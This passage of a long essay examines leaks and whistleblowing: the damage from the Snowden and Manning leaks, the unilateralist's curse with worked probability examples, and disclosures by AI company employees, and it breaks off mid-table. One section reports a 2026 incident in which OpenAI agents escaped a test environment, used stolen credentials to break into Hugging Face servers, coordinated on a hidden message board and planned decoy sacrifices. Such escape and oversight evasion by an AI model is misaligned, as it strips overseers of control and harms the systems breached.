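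Snowden's leaks also changed what companies did, without any new law. In 2012 Google had approved a plan to encrypt the traffic between its data centres, and it sped this up after the first articles. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way that the company itself couldn't undo, and by 2016 WhatsApp had end-to-end encryption for all its users' messages. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said in 2016 that the leaks had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years.

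Clapper meant this as a complaint. If his estimate is right, the leaks sped up a change that was coming anyway, which benefits people who want privacy and harms agencies that want to read messages. A company can't hand over the contents of messages it can't decrypt, though it can still supply account details and connection records.

The leaks had mixed consequences abroad too. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send personal data to the United States, in a case that Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had based on Snowden's revelations. Britain responded to the leaks with a 2016 law that put many of its bulk surveillance powers on a firmer legal footing.

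### How much damage the leaks did

Manning's trial produced the best public evidence of harm, because officials had to testify under oath and answer questions from the defence. In 2010 Admiral Mike Mullen, the top US military officer, had said WikiLeaks might already have blood on its hands. At Manning's sentencing three years later, prosecutors called Robert Carr, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage. He said the Taliban had killed an Afghan man and linked the killing to the leak. He then conceded that the man's name wasn't in the published files, and the judge disregarded the story. Carr knew of nobody who had died because the files named them.

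Some harm is well documented. The American ambassador to Mexico resigned after the cables revealed his criticism of the Mexican army, and Ecuador expelled its American ambassador over another cable. An Ethiopian journalist, Argaw Ashine, fled his country in 2011 after WikiLeaks published the unredacted cables and officials questioned him about a source mentioned in one of them. A State Department official testified at the trial that foreigners had become less willing to speak frankly to American diplomats. This is quite likely true, but nobody can measure the effect.

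*BuzzFeed News* obtained a heavily censored copy of the Pentagon's own assessment in 2017. According to the assessment, the Afghan files would have no significant effect on American operations but could seriously endanger informants and other Afghans. Officials had claimed much worse in public, but endangering those people was still a serious risk to take.

No comparable testimony exists for Snowden because he has not been tried. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee asserted that he had caused "tremendous damage" to national security, and said the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars limiting the damage and would eventually spend billions. This cost seems real, though the committee published no breakdown. Much of it comes from the documents he copied, published or not, because the Pentagon couldn't safely assume that Russia and China hadn't seen them, and careful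 editing by journalists doesn't reduce that part of the cost.

The committee kept most of its examples of lost intelligence secret. It also complained that the intelligence agencies had assessed the damage from only a small share of the documents and didn't plan to assess the rest. So even people with clearances may not know the total damage.

Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received Snowden's files, called the committee's summary dishonest and listed errors in it. For instance, the committee said that Snowden left army training because of shin splints, when he had broken his legs. Gellman had an obvious interest in the argument, but he seems to have been right about the errors he listed. They are a reason to distrust the committee's care and fairness, but because they mostly concern Snowden's biography, they are almost no evidence about whether a surveillance target in Yemen changed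 phones.

Outsiders have tried to check that sort of claim. In 2014 Recorded Future, a company that analyses online threats, reported that jihadist groups had released new encryption tools at a faster pace after Snowden's leaks. Later that year another company, Flashpoint, found no significant change in the encryption methods the groups used. Both might be right, since a group can release new software built on old methods. But neither company could tell whether the NSA had lost access to anyone's communications.

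Official claims may also overstate or understate the harm. Officials who want to deter leakers gain from exaggerating the damage. Those who have lost a valuable source may stay silent, because confirming the loss would help whoever caused it. The Moalin case is a warning against simply trusting officials' descriptions of classified evidence, but it concerned the benefits of a programme, not the harm from a leak. It is fair to conclude that Snowden did some expensive damage, and that the public cannot tell how much intelligence the agencies lost.

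### Tighter secrecy afterwards

Governments react to leaks by guarding their secrets more closely. After the September 2001 attacks, investigators blamed agencies for failing to share what they knew, and the State Department made its cables available on a network that the military also used. Manning got the cables from that network. In late 2010 the department cut the network's access to its cable database, so thousands of people who had done nothing wrong lost a source of information.

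In October 2011 President Obama ordered every agency that handles classified information to set up an insider-threat programme to spot employees who might leak, spy or do other damage. Agencies monitor the use of classified computers and train staff to report worrying behaviour. McClatchy's reporters found in 2013 that the effort had spread to bodies such as the Peace Corps, and that a Pentagon document equated leaking with aiding the enemy. Behaviour that might suggest a spy, such as working late and criticising policy, might also be that of the employee most likely to notice that something is wrong.

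These programmes didn't stop Snowden, who copied his files after Obama's order. According to Reuters, the NSA hadn't yet installed its latest monitoring software at his site in Hawaii. The agency then began requiring two people for some of the tasks he had done alone. In 2014 Clapper also barred intelligence employees from discussing even unclassified intelligence matters with reporters without permission.

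Snowden's leaks also made the government more open in some ways. Officials released a lot of material about surveillance, and the secret court began explaining its decisions. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board noted that nearly all the official releases concerned programmes that had already leaked, so they weren't much evidence of a new attitude to secrecy. After a leak, then, the public may know more about one programme while fewer insiders can see the next. An AI company could easily react similarly by letting fewer researchers read its safety tests.

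### Why famous leaks are a biased sample

Jaffer makes a powerful case for leakers by listing what they revealed: the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the CIA's secret prisons, mass surveillance and civilian deaths from drone strikes. But he chose these cases because they mattered, so they can't show how often leaks matter.

Leaking is common. In a survey of former senior federal officials that Martin Linsky published in the 1980s, 42 per cent said they had leaked to the press. In 2017, agencies sent the Justice Department 120 reports of suspected leaks of classified information, few of which are well known.

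A leak enters history only if a journalist thinks the material worth printing, an editor agrees, readers care, and someone years later thinks it a good example of something. Leaks that expose a scandal tend to meet all of these conditions. But when a leak only ruins an intelligence operation, the government has good reason to keep the details secret.

Suppose that out of 1,000 leaks, 10 expose serious wrongdoing, 50 do real damage for no public benefit, and 940 make no difference. If people remember eight of the good leaks and four of the bad ones, two-thirds of the famous leaks will be good, compared with one per cent of all leaks. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones, but an employee who reasoned from the famous cases would still be far too optimistic.

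Defenders of leaking might reply that most of the 1,000 aren't whistleblowing. Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group, seems mainly to have wanted to impress his friends, and nobody cites him as a precedent. It is fair to leave him out, but not someone who sincerely believed she had found a scandal and was wrong. Such people are the easiest to miss, because an editor may turn them away, or their story may run on an inside page and soon be forgotten.

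The sample also misses some of the good that leaking does. When an official abandons an illegal plan for fear that it will leak, there is no scandal to remember. Benkler cares most about this deterrent effect, which nobody has measured. A researcher with the right clearances could at least go through all 120 reports from 2017 and judge what each leak achieved and what harm it did, but the results would probably be classified.

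## Why one person's judgement is risky when many hold the secret

Many people could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, and it took only one of them to do it. When several people hold a secret and each decides alone, it comes out as soon as one of them thinks it should, however many of the others disagree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, somebody will take it more often than is best, because the person most optimistic about the action decides. An employee who thinks her company is heading for disaster may well be optimistic about disclosure.

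One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They knew this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought that undermining nuclear secrecy was worth the risk. Bostrom and his co-authors say it may be too soon to tell whether the staff were wrong. Even if they were right, one magazine was able to reveal what four governments had chosen to keep secret.

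### How the model works

The curse is a relative of the winner's curse in auctions. If bidders have to guess what something is worth, the person with the highest guess wins, and the highest guess is probably too high. The model applied to a secret goes like this:

1. N people know the secret. All of them want to disclose it if, and only if, disclosure would do more good than harm.
2. Disclosure has a true value, V, which is positive if it does net good and negative if it does net harm. Nobody knows V.
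3. Each person makes an estimate, which equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low.
4. Anyone whose estimate is above zero discloses.
5. One disclosure is enough.

Suppose V is negative, and call the chance that any one person wrongly thinks it positive p. Everyone stays silent with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody discloses is

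P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, then p = 1 − F(−V), and the formula becomes P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the true value of disclosure, V, is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error. One person discloses only if her error is greater than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. Among ten equally cautious people, at least one discloses 82 per cent of the time.

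They can correct for this by using a higher threshold for disclosure. If each of them discloses only when her estimate is above about 1.12, each acts with a probability of 1.7 per cent, and the chance that somebody acts falls back to 16 per cent. But the higher threshold also makes good disclosures less likely. The table shows the chance of a disclosure when V is −1 and when it is +1.

| People who would really act | Harmful (V = −1), bar at 0 | Harmful, bar at 1.12 | Beneficial (V = +1), bar at 0 | Beneficial, bar at 1.12 |
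|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 84% | 45% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% | over 99% | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 16% | over 99% | over 99% |

When ten people are willing to disclose, the higher bar prevents almost no beneficial disclosures, because somebody will still make them. But if only one person is willing, the higher bar reduces her chance of making a beneficial disclosure to 45 per cent, from 84 per cent if she simply trusted her own estimate.

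So N has to be the number of people who would act if they thought disclosure was right, which may be far smaller than the number who know the secret. Suppose a thousand employees have read a worrying test report, and 999 of them are too frightened of losing their jobs to ever leak it. The remaining employee is effectively alone. If she sets her threshold for disclosure as though all thousand might leak the report, the public will probably never hear about it.

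Bostrom and colleagues also calculate the best threshold for acting when V itself is uncertain. If good and bad actions are equally common, the threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. But if most of the leaks people consider would do harm, even someone acting alone should want an estimate well above zero.

The opposite problem arises when a project needs everyone's cooperation. Any one person can then block it, so it goes ahead only if the most pessimistic person agrees. If ten researchers decide to publish a warning only if all ten sign it, they will publish too few warnings.

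### The principle of conformity

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity. Under this principle, someone in this position who is acting for the common good should lower her chance of acting alone, by enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. This would reduce unilateral disclosures without ruling them out. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

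The simplest way to reduce this risk is for the people who hold the secret to share their evidence and reasoning, which may lead them to agree. But a potential leaker often can't do this safely. Manning confided in someone who reported her within days. Sharing the information may also be dangerous in itself, and people who have heard the same arguments sometimes still disagree.

Each person can also correct her own estimate. Suppose an engineer thinks her company's test results should be public. Her choice matters only if everyone else who could release them decides not to, and their decisions are some evidence that she has missed something. She should therefore ask how good disclosure would look if her estimate were the most favourable in the group. Sensible bidders at auctions bid less than they think the item is worth for the same reason.

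People who reason like this can weaken the curse without communicating. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes a case in which each person sees a green light for "act" or a red one for "don't act", and a green light is right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose there are 15 people, disclosure is as likely to be good as bad, and the stakes are equal either way. If everyone who sees green discloses, a disclosure that would be harmful has a 99 per cent chance of happening. The best rule they can all follow is to disclose on a green light only about 15 per cent of the time, at random. Under that rule, the chance that somebody discloses is 43 per cent if disclosure would be harmful and 82 per cent if it would be beneficial.

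Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical people who can't communicate all follow the best shared rule for deciding whether to act, none of them can improve the expected result by departing from it alone. The curse therefore affects people who act on their first impression, and it can be avoided even when many people hold a secret.

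Even with the best rule, the 15 people in the example make a harmful disclosure more than 40 per cent of the time, whereas a simple majority vote among them would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. To use the rule, they also need to know how many people hold the secret and how reliable their information is. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually do this sort of calculation, and it is hard to imagine a frightened employee doing it.

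The last suggestion in "The Unilateralist's Curse" is to keep your own opinion but let the group decide whether to act, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or one procedure would work, even a rule that only the tallest person may act. More plausibly, people could obey existing institutions, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority of those able to act would approve. Scientists did something like this in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines.

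Deferring to institutions is much less attractive when the institution is keeping the secret. A confidentiality agreement that forbids every disclosure prevents excessive disclosure, but it also prevents good disclosures. The paper concedes that following the rule of deferring to institutions may sometimes mean deferring to a biased procedure. A company deciding whether to reveal its own accident is an extreme example of that bias.

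### The difficulty with Ellsberg

Bostrom and his co-authors raise the Ellsberg case as an objection to their own argument. Most people cleared to read the Pentagon Papers presumably didn't think that leaking them to the press would serve the common good, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have had to conclude that he shouldn't leak. The 2016 paper says this "might seem an undesirable outcome", and the 2013 version calls the implication unpalatable.

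They suggest that the vote could include outsiders. Perhaps the American public, or opponents of the war around the world, would have voted for release. This may preserve the verdict on Ellsberg, but it means the principle can't be applied until someone decides who gets a vote. A leaker who wants to leak can usually think of an electorate that would support her, though the people who might be bombed because of the leak would presumably vote against it.

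Outsiders also can't vote on whether to release a secret they don't know. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues propose imagining that outsiders knew the secret, and asking whether they would want it released in the real world, where they don't know it. This is close to Walzer's idea that a whistleblower bets on what her fellow citizens will later say. It has the same weakness, because the person who imagines the vote also decides its result.

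Polling only insiders could give a biased result, though. The paper points out that some people can't take an action only because they thought it a bad idea and never acquired the means, so a poll of those who can act would overstate support for it. In an AI company, a poll of current staff could instead understate support for a warning, because many of the people most likely to favour one may have found the company's risks intolerable and quit or turned down the job.

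The 2013 version also acknowledges that conformity can help the wrong people. If the bosses of a criminal cartel each defer to the majority, the cartel lasts longer, and society would be better off if any of them walked out on a whim. The bosses might even believe they were serving the common good.

### Is the curse mostly good?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not be better off if everyone in history had followed their principle, because dissidents often did good things that most of their contemporaries opposed. They suspect that people may remember the successes better, a bias that also affects the list of famous leaks. They also suggest that people in the past may have been so deferential that a tendency to act alone brought them closer to the right amount of independence.

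*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, builds on this concession. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. The essay argues that loyalty, the wish to fit in and the punishment of dissenters still hold people back, and that a general principle of conformity would hold them back further. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but says that people there already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor factor.

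The essay is right that the pressures against acting alone remain. But its list of heroes is weak evidence, for the reason the paper gives, and it makes its exception too hastily. The staff of *The Progressive* meant well. So did the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He first resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

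Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society usually copes with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer flags possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where there are no such safeguards: for small risks of extreme harm, in poorly regulated fields, and with new technologies. He gives future artificial intelligence as an example of all three.

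An employee who gives a document to a careful editor is like the drug researcher, because someone else will check it before anything irreversible happens. Nobody makes that check when an employee uploads model weights to a public website.

Armstrong's argument also applies to the companies. He says a large technology company about to give a new product to huge numbers of people shouldn't rely on its own first judgement of the harms and benefits. If several AI companies could each release a dangerous kind of model, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. An employee who leaks to stop the release may therefore be one unilateralist trying to restrain another. She could still be wrong to leak, but if she stayed silent, the company would make the decision rather than society as a whole.

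### What colleagues' silence shows

The engineer who corrects her estimate treats her colleagues' silence as evidence against disclosure. This makes sense only if they would have spoken up had they thought it right, and often they wouldn't have. When Fulbright failed to publish the Pentagon Papers, his aide worried that the Senate would stop receiving classified material, which has little bearing on whether the public should have seen them. A commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that some of the officials who stayed silent had also helped to run the war, so they weren't considering only the common good.

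People also keep quiet because they expect somebody else to speak. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which one player divided a pot of money and only some of the others, the insiders, knew how big it was. When the pot was large, an insider had nothing to gain by revealing its size except fairness to the outsiders. Close to 60 per cent of insiders revealed it when nobody else could, compared with 20 per cent when a second insider could too.

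If two insiders each independently speak 20 per cent of the time, at least one speaks 36 per cent of the time. Adding a second person who knew the secret therefore made it less likely to come out, the opposite of what the curse predicts. A game about dividing money is very different from leaking state secrets, but a similar pattern appears in offices. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) describes a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, and experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. The more widely known people thought a problem was, the less willing each was to raise it with management. This held even after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would make a difference.

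Fear also makes colleagues' silence weaker evidence that they see nothing wrong. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will and that they could lose lucrative future payouts. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned that their firing would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right that they broke its rules on sensitive information, colleagues who aren't sure what those rules forbid will probably say less.

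An employee can sometimes learn more by asking her colleagues than by observing their silence. If five colleagues who have read the same report explain in private why publishing it would be a mistake, that is much stronger evidence against publishing than the silence of five hundred. If they say that it should come out but that they can't afford to lose their jobs, she has learnt that few people would act on that judgement and that her own estimate of the value of publishing isn't unusually high.

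### Errors that colleagues share

The model assumes that people make independent mistakes. Colleagues at an AI company read the same test reports and hear the same forecasts, so many of their mistakes will be the same. In the example with ten people and a V of −1, if half the variance in each person's error comes from a source they all share, the chance that somebody discloses falls from 82 to about 54 per cent. If they share the whole error, a disclosure is no more likely with ten people than with one.

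When colleagues' judgements rest on the same source, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but their agreement is also less informative. If nine colleagues think a model is safe because they all trust the same head of testing, an employee who disagrees with them is disagreeing with one opinion rather than nine. A vote wouldn't help much, because voting cancels out only the mistakes that people don't share.

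Colleagues may also all be biased against disclosure. Staff who own shares in the company, are fond of their workmates and believe in the mission will tend to underrate the value of an embarrassing disclosure. If all ten people in the example underrate it by 1, somebody makes the harmful disclosure only 21 per cent of the time, not far above the 16 per cent for one unbiased person. If they also raised their threshold for disclosing to 1.12, they would overcorrect. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in the 2013 version that the curse can offset a shared bias like this, but suggest that such cases may be rare. They may be more common in companies that pay people partly in shares.

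A shared bias could also favour disclosure. A safety team that has spent years imagining catastrophes may read an ambiguous test result as a sign of one, and its members will find one another's agreement very persuasive. The employee should therefore look for someone competent with different information and incentives, though secrecy rules make such people hard to consult.

### Disclosures that cannot be undone

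The curse is worse when people can't reverse an action, but it applies even when they can, because undoing the action takes effort. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, warns that "just one well-meaning scientist" can permanently release dangerous technical knowledge. His example is the paper that described how to build horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially supplied DNA. The virus did no physical harm, but journalists publicly explained what the technique made possible.

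A disclosure can't be undone, but someone who stays silent can usually still speak later. This is a reason to wait when speaking and staying silent look about equally good, especially if more evidence is coming. The reason is weaker when a deadline is close. Katharine Gun had only weeks before the invasion of Iraq, and a warning would have been much less useful afterwards. If an AI company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, its employees' silence may be as irreversible as a leak.

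Secrecy can do lasting damage too. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, describe researchers who announced in 2013 that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from terrorists, which also made it harder for other laboratories to check the claim or work on a treatment. When other laboratories did examine the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

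Lewis and colleagues conclude that the bar for disclosure should rise with the severity of the worst possible outcome. They contrast the toxin, which terrorists might have used as a weapon, with a 2001 mousepox experiment whose results suggested how to make smallpox resistant to vaccines and so, at worst, threatened civilisation. They argue that uncertainty about how dangerous information is should normally make people more careful, because underestimating the danger does more harm than overestimating it.

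They also recommend looking for options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, such as checking who gets access. An employee can often describe a danger without explaining how to reproduce it, or show the evidence to one qualified outsider before making it public. If the outsider finds a mistake, the employee can still decide not to publish. But she has to trust the outsider, who now holds the secret too and could decide to release it.

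## What AI company employees have disclosed so far

Showing evidence to even one qualified outsider can endanger an AI employee's career, though it seems a cautious way to raise an alarm. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them say managers told them the reason was their contact with outside safety groups. They deny doing anything improper. Most earlier disclosures from AI companies involved very little secret material, and several involved none.

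### OpenAI in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members. By his account, managers were unhappy about this and he got a formal warning.

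OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking. He says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi points out that Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, but warns that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. OpenAI later said Aschenbrenner's security concerns hadn't led to his departure. Without the document, outsiders can't tell whether it contained anything a rival would have wanted.

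Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, resigned the same month because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. This put at risk his vested shares, which were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms in May, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the agreement. The terms helped to explain why so few former employees had spoken out.

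Kokotajlo later told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this and then admitted it. Of the 2024 disclosures, this one comes closest to Jubb's definition of whistleblowing, because Kokotajlo accused an organisation of a specific breach that others could check.

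In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that VentureBeat printed in full. Six of them withheld their names. They asked companies to do four things:

- stop forbidding criticism
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts
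- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The last request is roughly Delmas's act condition, written as a staff policy. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily, and they released none themselves, so readers learned that thirteen people were worried but not what they had seen. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter as part of a familiar cycle, in which executives lose interest in a safety team, some of its members speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation. OpenAI had broken up its superalignment team a few weeks before the letter.

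In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators. The next month Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for records of changes to the agreements, employees' requests to make disclosures, and any SEC investigations. According to Longterm Wiki, he also cited reports that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model. The SEC complaint is the least controversial of the 2024 disclosures because it went to a regulator whose job includes receiving such complaints.

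Kokotajlo and other former employees later filed a court brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots, Fortune reported, and some of them also signed an open letter about the company's restructuring.

### Public warnings in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for a way to slow AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Signing a letter takes much less courage when your employer supports it, but more than a thousand signatures are also much harder to dismiss as the work of a few malcontents.

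Jacob Coxon, acting alone, announced on X on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing each other to build superintelligence. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Within days, three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate were backing the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

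Coxon gave his opinion and released no documents, yet he probably got more attention than any AI employee before him. This may be partly because the public, which couldn't verify his fears, already had evidence it could check. Earlier that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each admitted that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

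The worst of those incidents involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. ABC News reported that the agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers in search of information they needed for a task. OpenAI failed to detect the intrusion for several days, according to an August letter from the office of Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. The agents also built a message board to coordinate, and some planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys, according to Senator Blumenthal's office (2026).

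OpenAI let two outside groups examine its internal records: METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had six days, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). METR published its findings on 26 August under a title that included the word "brief". Two weeks later, Senator Richard Blumenthal told OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company might have limited the audit, and that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged.

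Months before the intrusion, two employees reportedly warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, since *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes it from a letter by House Democrats, who relied on the *New York Times*. If it is accurate, it is the clearest known case of AI employees raising a concern internally, failing to get it addressed, and turning out to be right. The Democrats also complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

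### The October dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the investigation. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the intrusion. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made famous.

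OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three employees it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. When they protested, it called their conduct a breach of trust and denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that these violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not publicly specified what they did.

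The three gave their version on 8 October in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they also posted online. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three rather different situations:

- **Korbak** needed close contact with METR to do his job. The investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. They say he made every effort to follow the policies that existed at the time.
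- **Balesni** was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that humans can follow what a model is doing and why. He kept his managers informed, believed that senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and IT didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

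Each has also described what they were told when they lost their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing, and a security guard walked him out. Balesni says a manager told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the company cited the executive's email.

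These accounts are hard to reconcile with what OpenAI told reporters. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A manager may have explained the dismissal poorly to Korbak, or the company may not want to say publicly that it dismissed someone for talking to its own auditor. It may also have found things that none of the three has mentioned.

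### What nobody outside knows

The public still doesn't know exactly what the three shared, or with whom. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood at the time.

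Disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking, though they look bad. Leakers would want them, but many people who work on security use them by default. They also hurt the researchers, who can no longer produce the messages to show that they were harmless.

In their letter, the researchers say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Balesni wrote separately that he never shared company intellectual property. The letter doesn't rule out sharing highly confidential information, because an employee can give it to an auditor without exceeding his mandate, and that would not be a leak. The dispute may therefore be about who had permission to say what. The investigation's rules were still being written, so both sides could sincerely believe they are right.

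OpenAI has some legitimate reasons for keeping quiet. It can hardly publish the secret that it accuses someone of revealing, and employers rarely discuss individual dismissals. But its silence makes the accusation impossible to answer. Korbak and colleagues say they heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but that nobody at the company had raised this with them. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by privately showing its evidence to an outsider whom both sides trust. Until that happens, the claims of retaliation and misconduct both remain allegations.

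The episode does include what looks like an ordinary leak. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model was causing concern because it might make the model harder to monitor. Nobody has publicly identified the source. Korbak and colleagues deny that it was any of them, and say the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. They don't explain how. Perhaps rivals who learn that a technique works become less willing to promise not to use it. If so, the leak is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because someone who was presumably worried about monitoring made it harder for colleagues with the same worry to address it.

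### Reactions

On the day the news broke, Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers and asked what it was hiding. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who found it odd that Altman would call for slower development and allegedly fire "the very people hired to keep us safe." These reactions came a week before the researchers gave their own account, when nobody outside the company knew what they had done.

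Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, declined to judge the dismissals until he knew what the three had shared. But he said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and that in his opinion no law should.

Colleagues have said less in public. METR declined to comment. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations to keep outside safety auditors inside the company, preserve monitorability, and let staff talk openly with outside researchers. In the same memo, the leader denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. Forlini describes continuing controversy among the staff, and Wang urged them to take a stand. It is hard to tell how many agree with her, since those she says are afraid would be the least likely to say so.

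On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there was independent oversight.

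According to Constantin, OpenAI said on the day of the Democrats' letter that it had replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring tools, and that the tools raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. This is encouraging if true, but it also supports the two employees' earlier claim that the old monitoring wasn't good enough.

### The cases compared

| Case | Disclosure | Recipients | Tried first | What followed |
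|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2023–24 | Security memo; later a brainstorming document | Board members; three outside researchers | Colleagues and managers | Warning, then dismissal |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Exit terms; Microsoft's test in India | Public and press | Urged Altman to put more effort into safety | OpenAI dropped the terms; Microsoft admitted the test |
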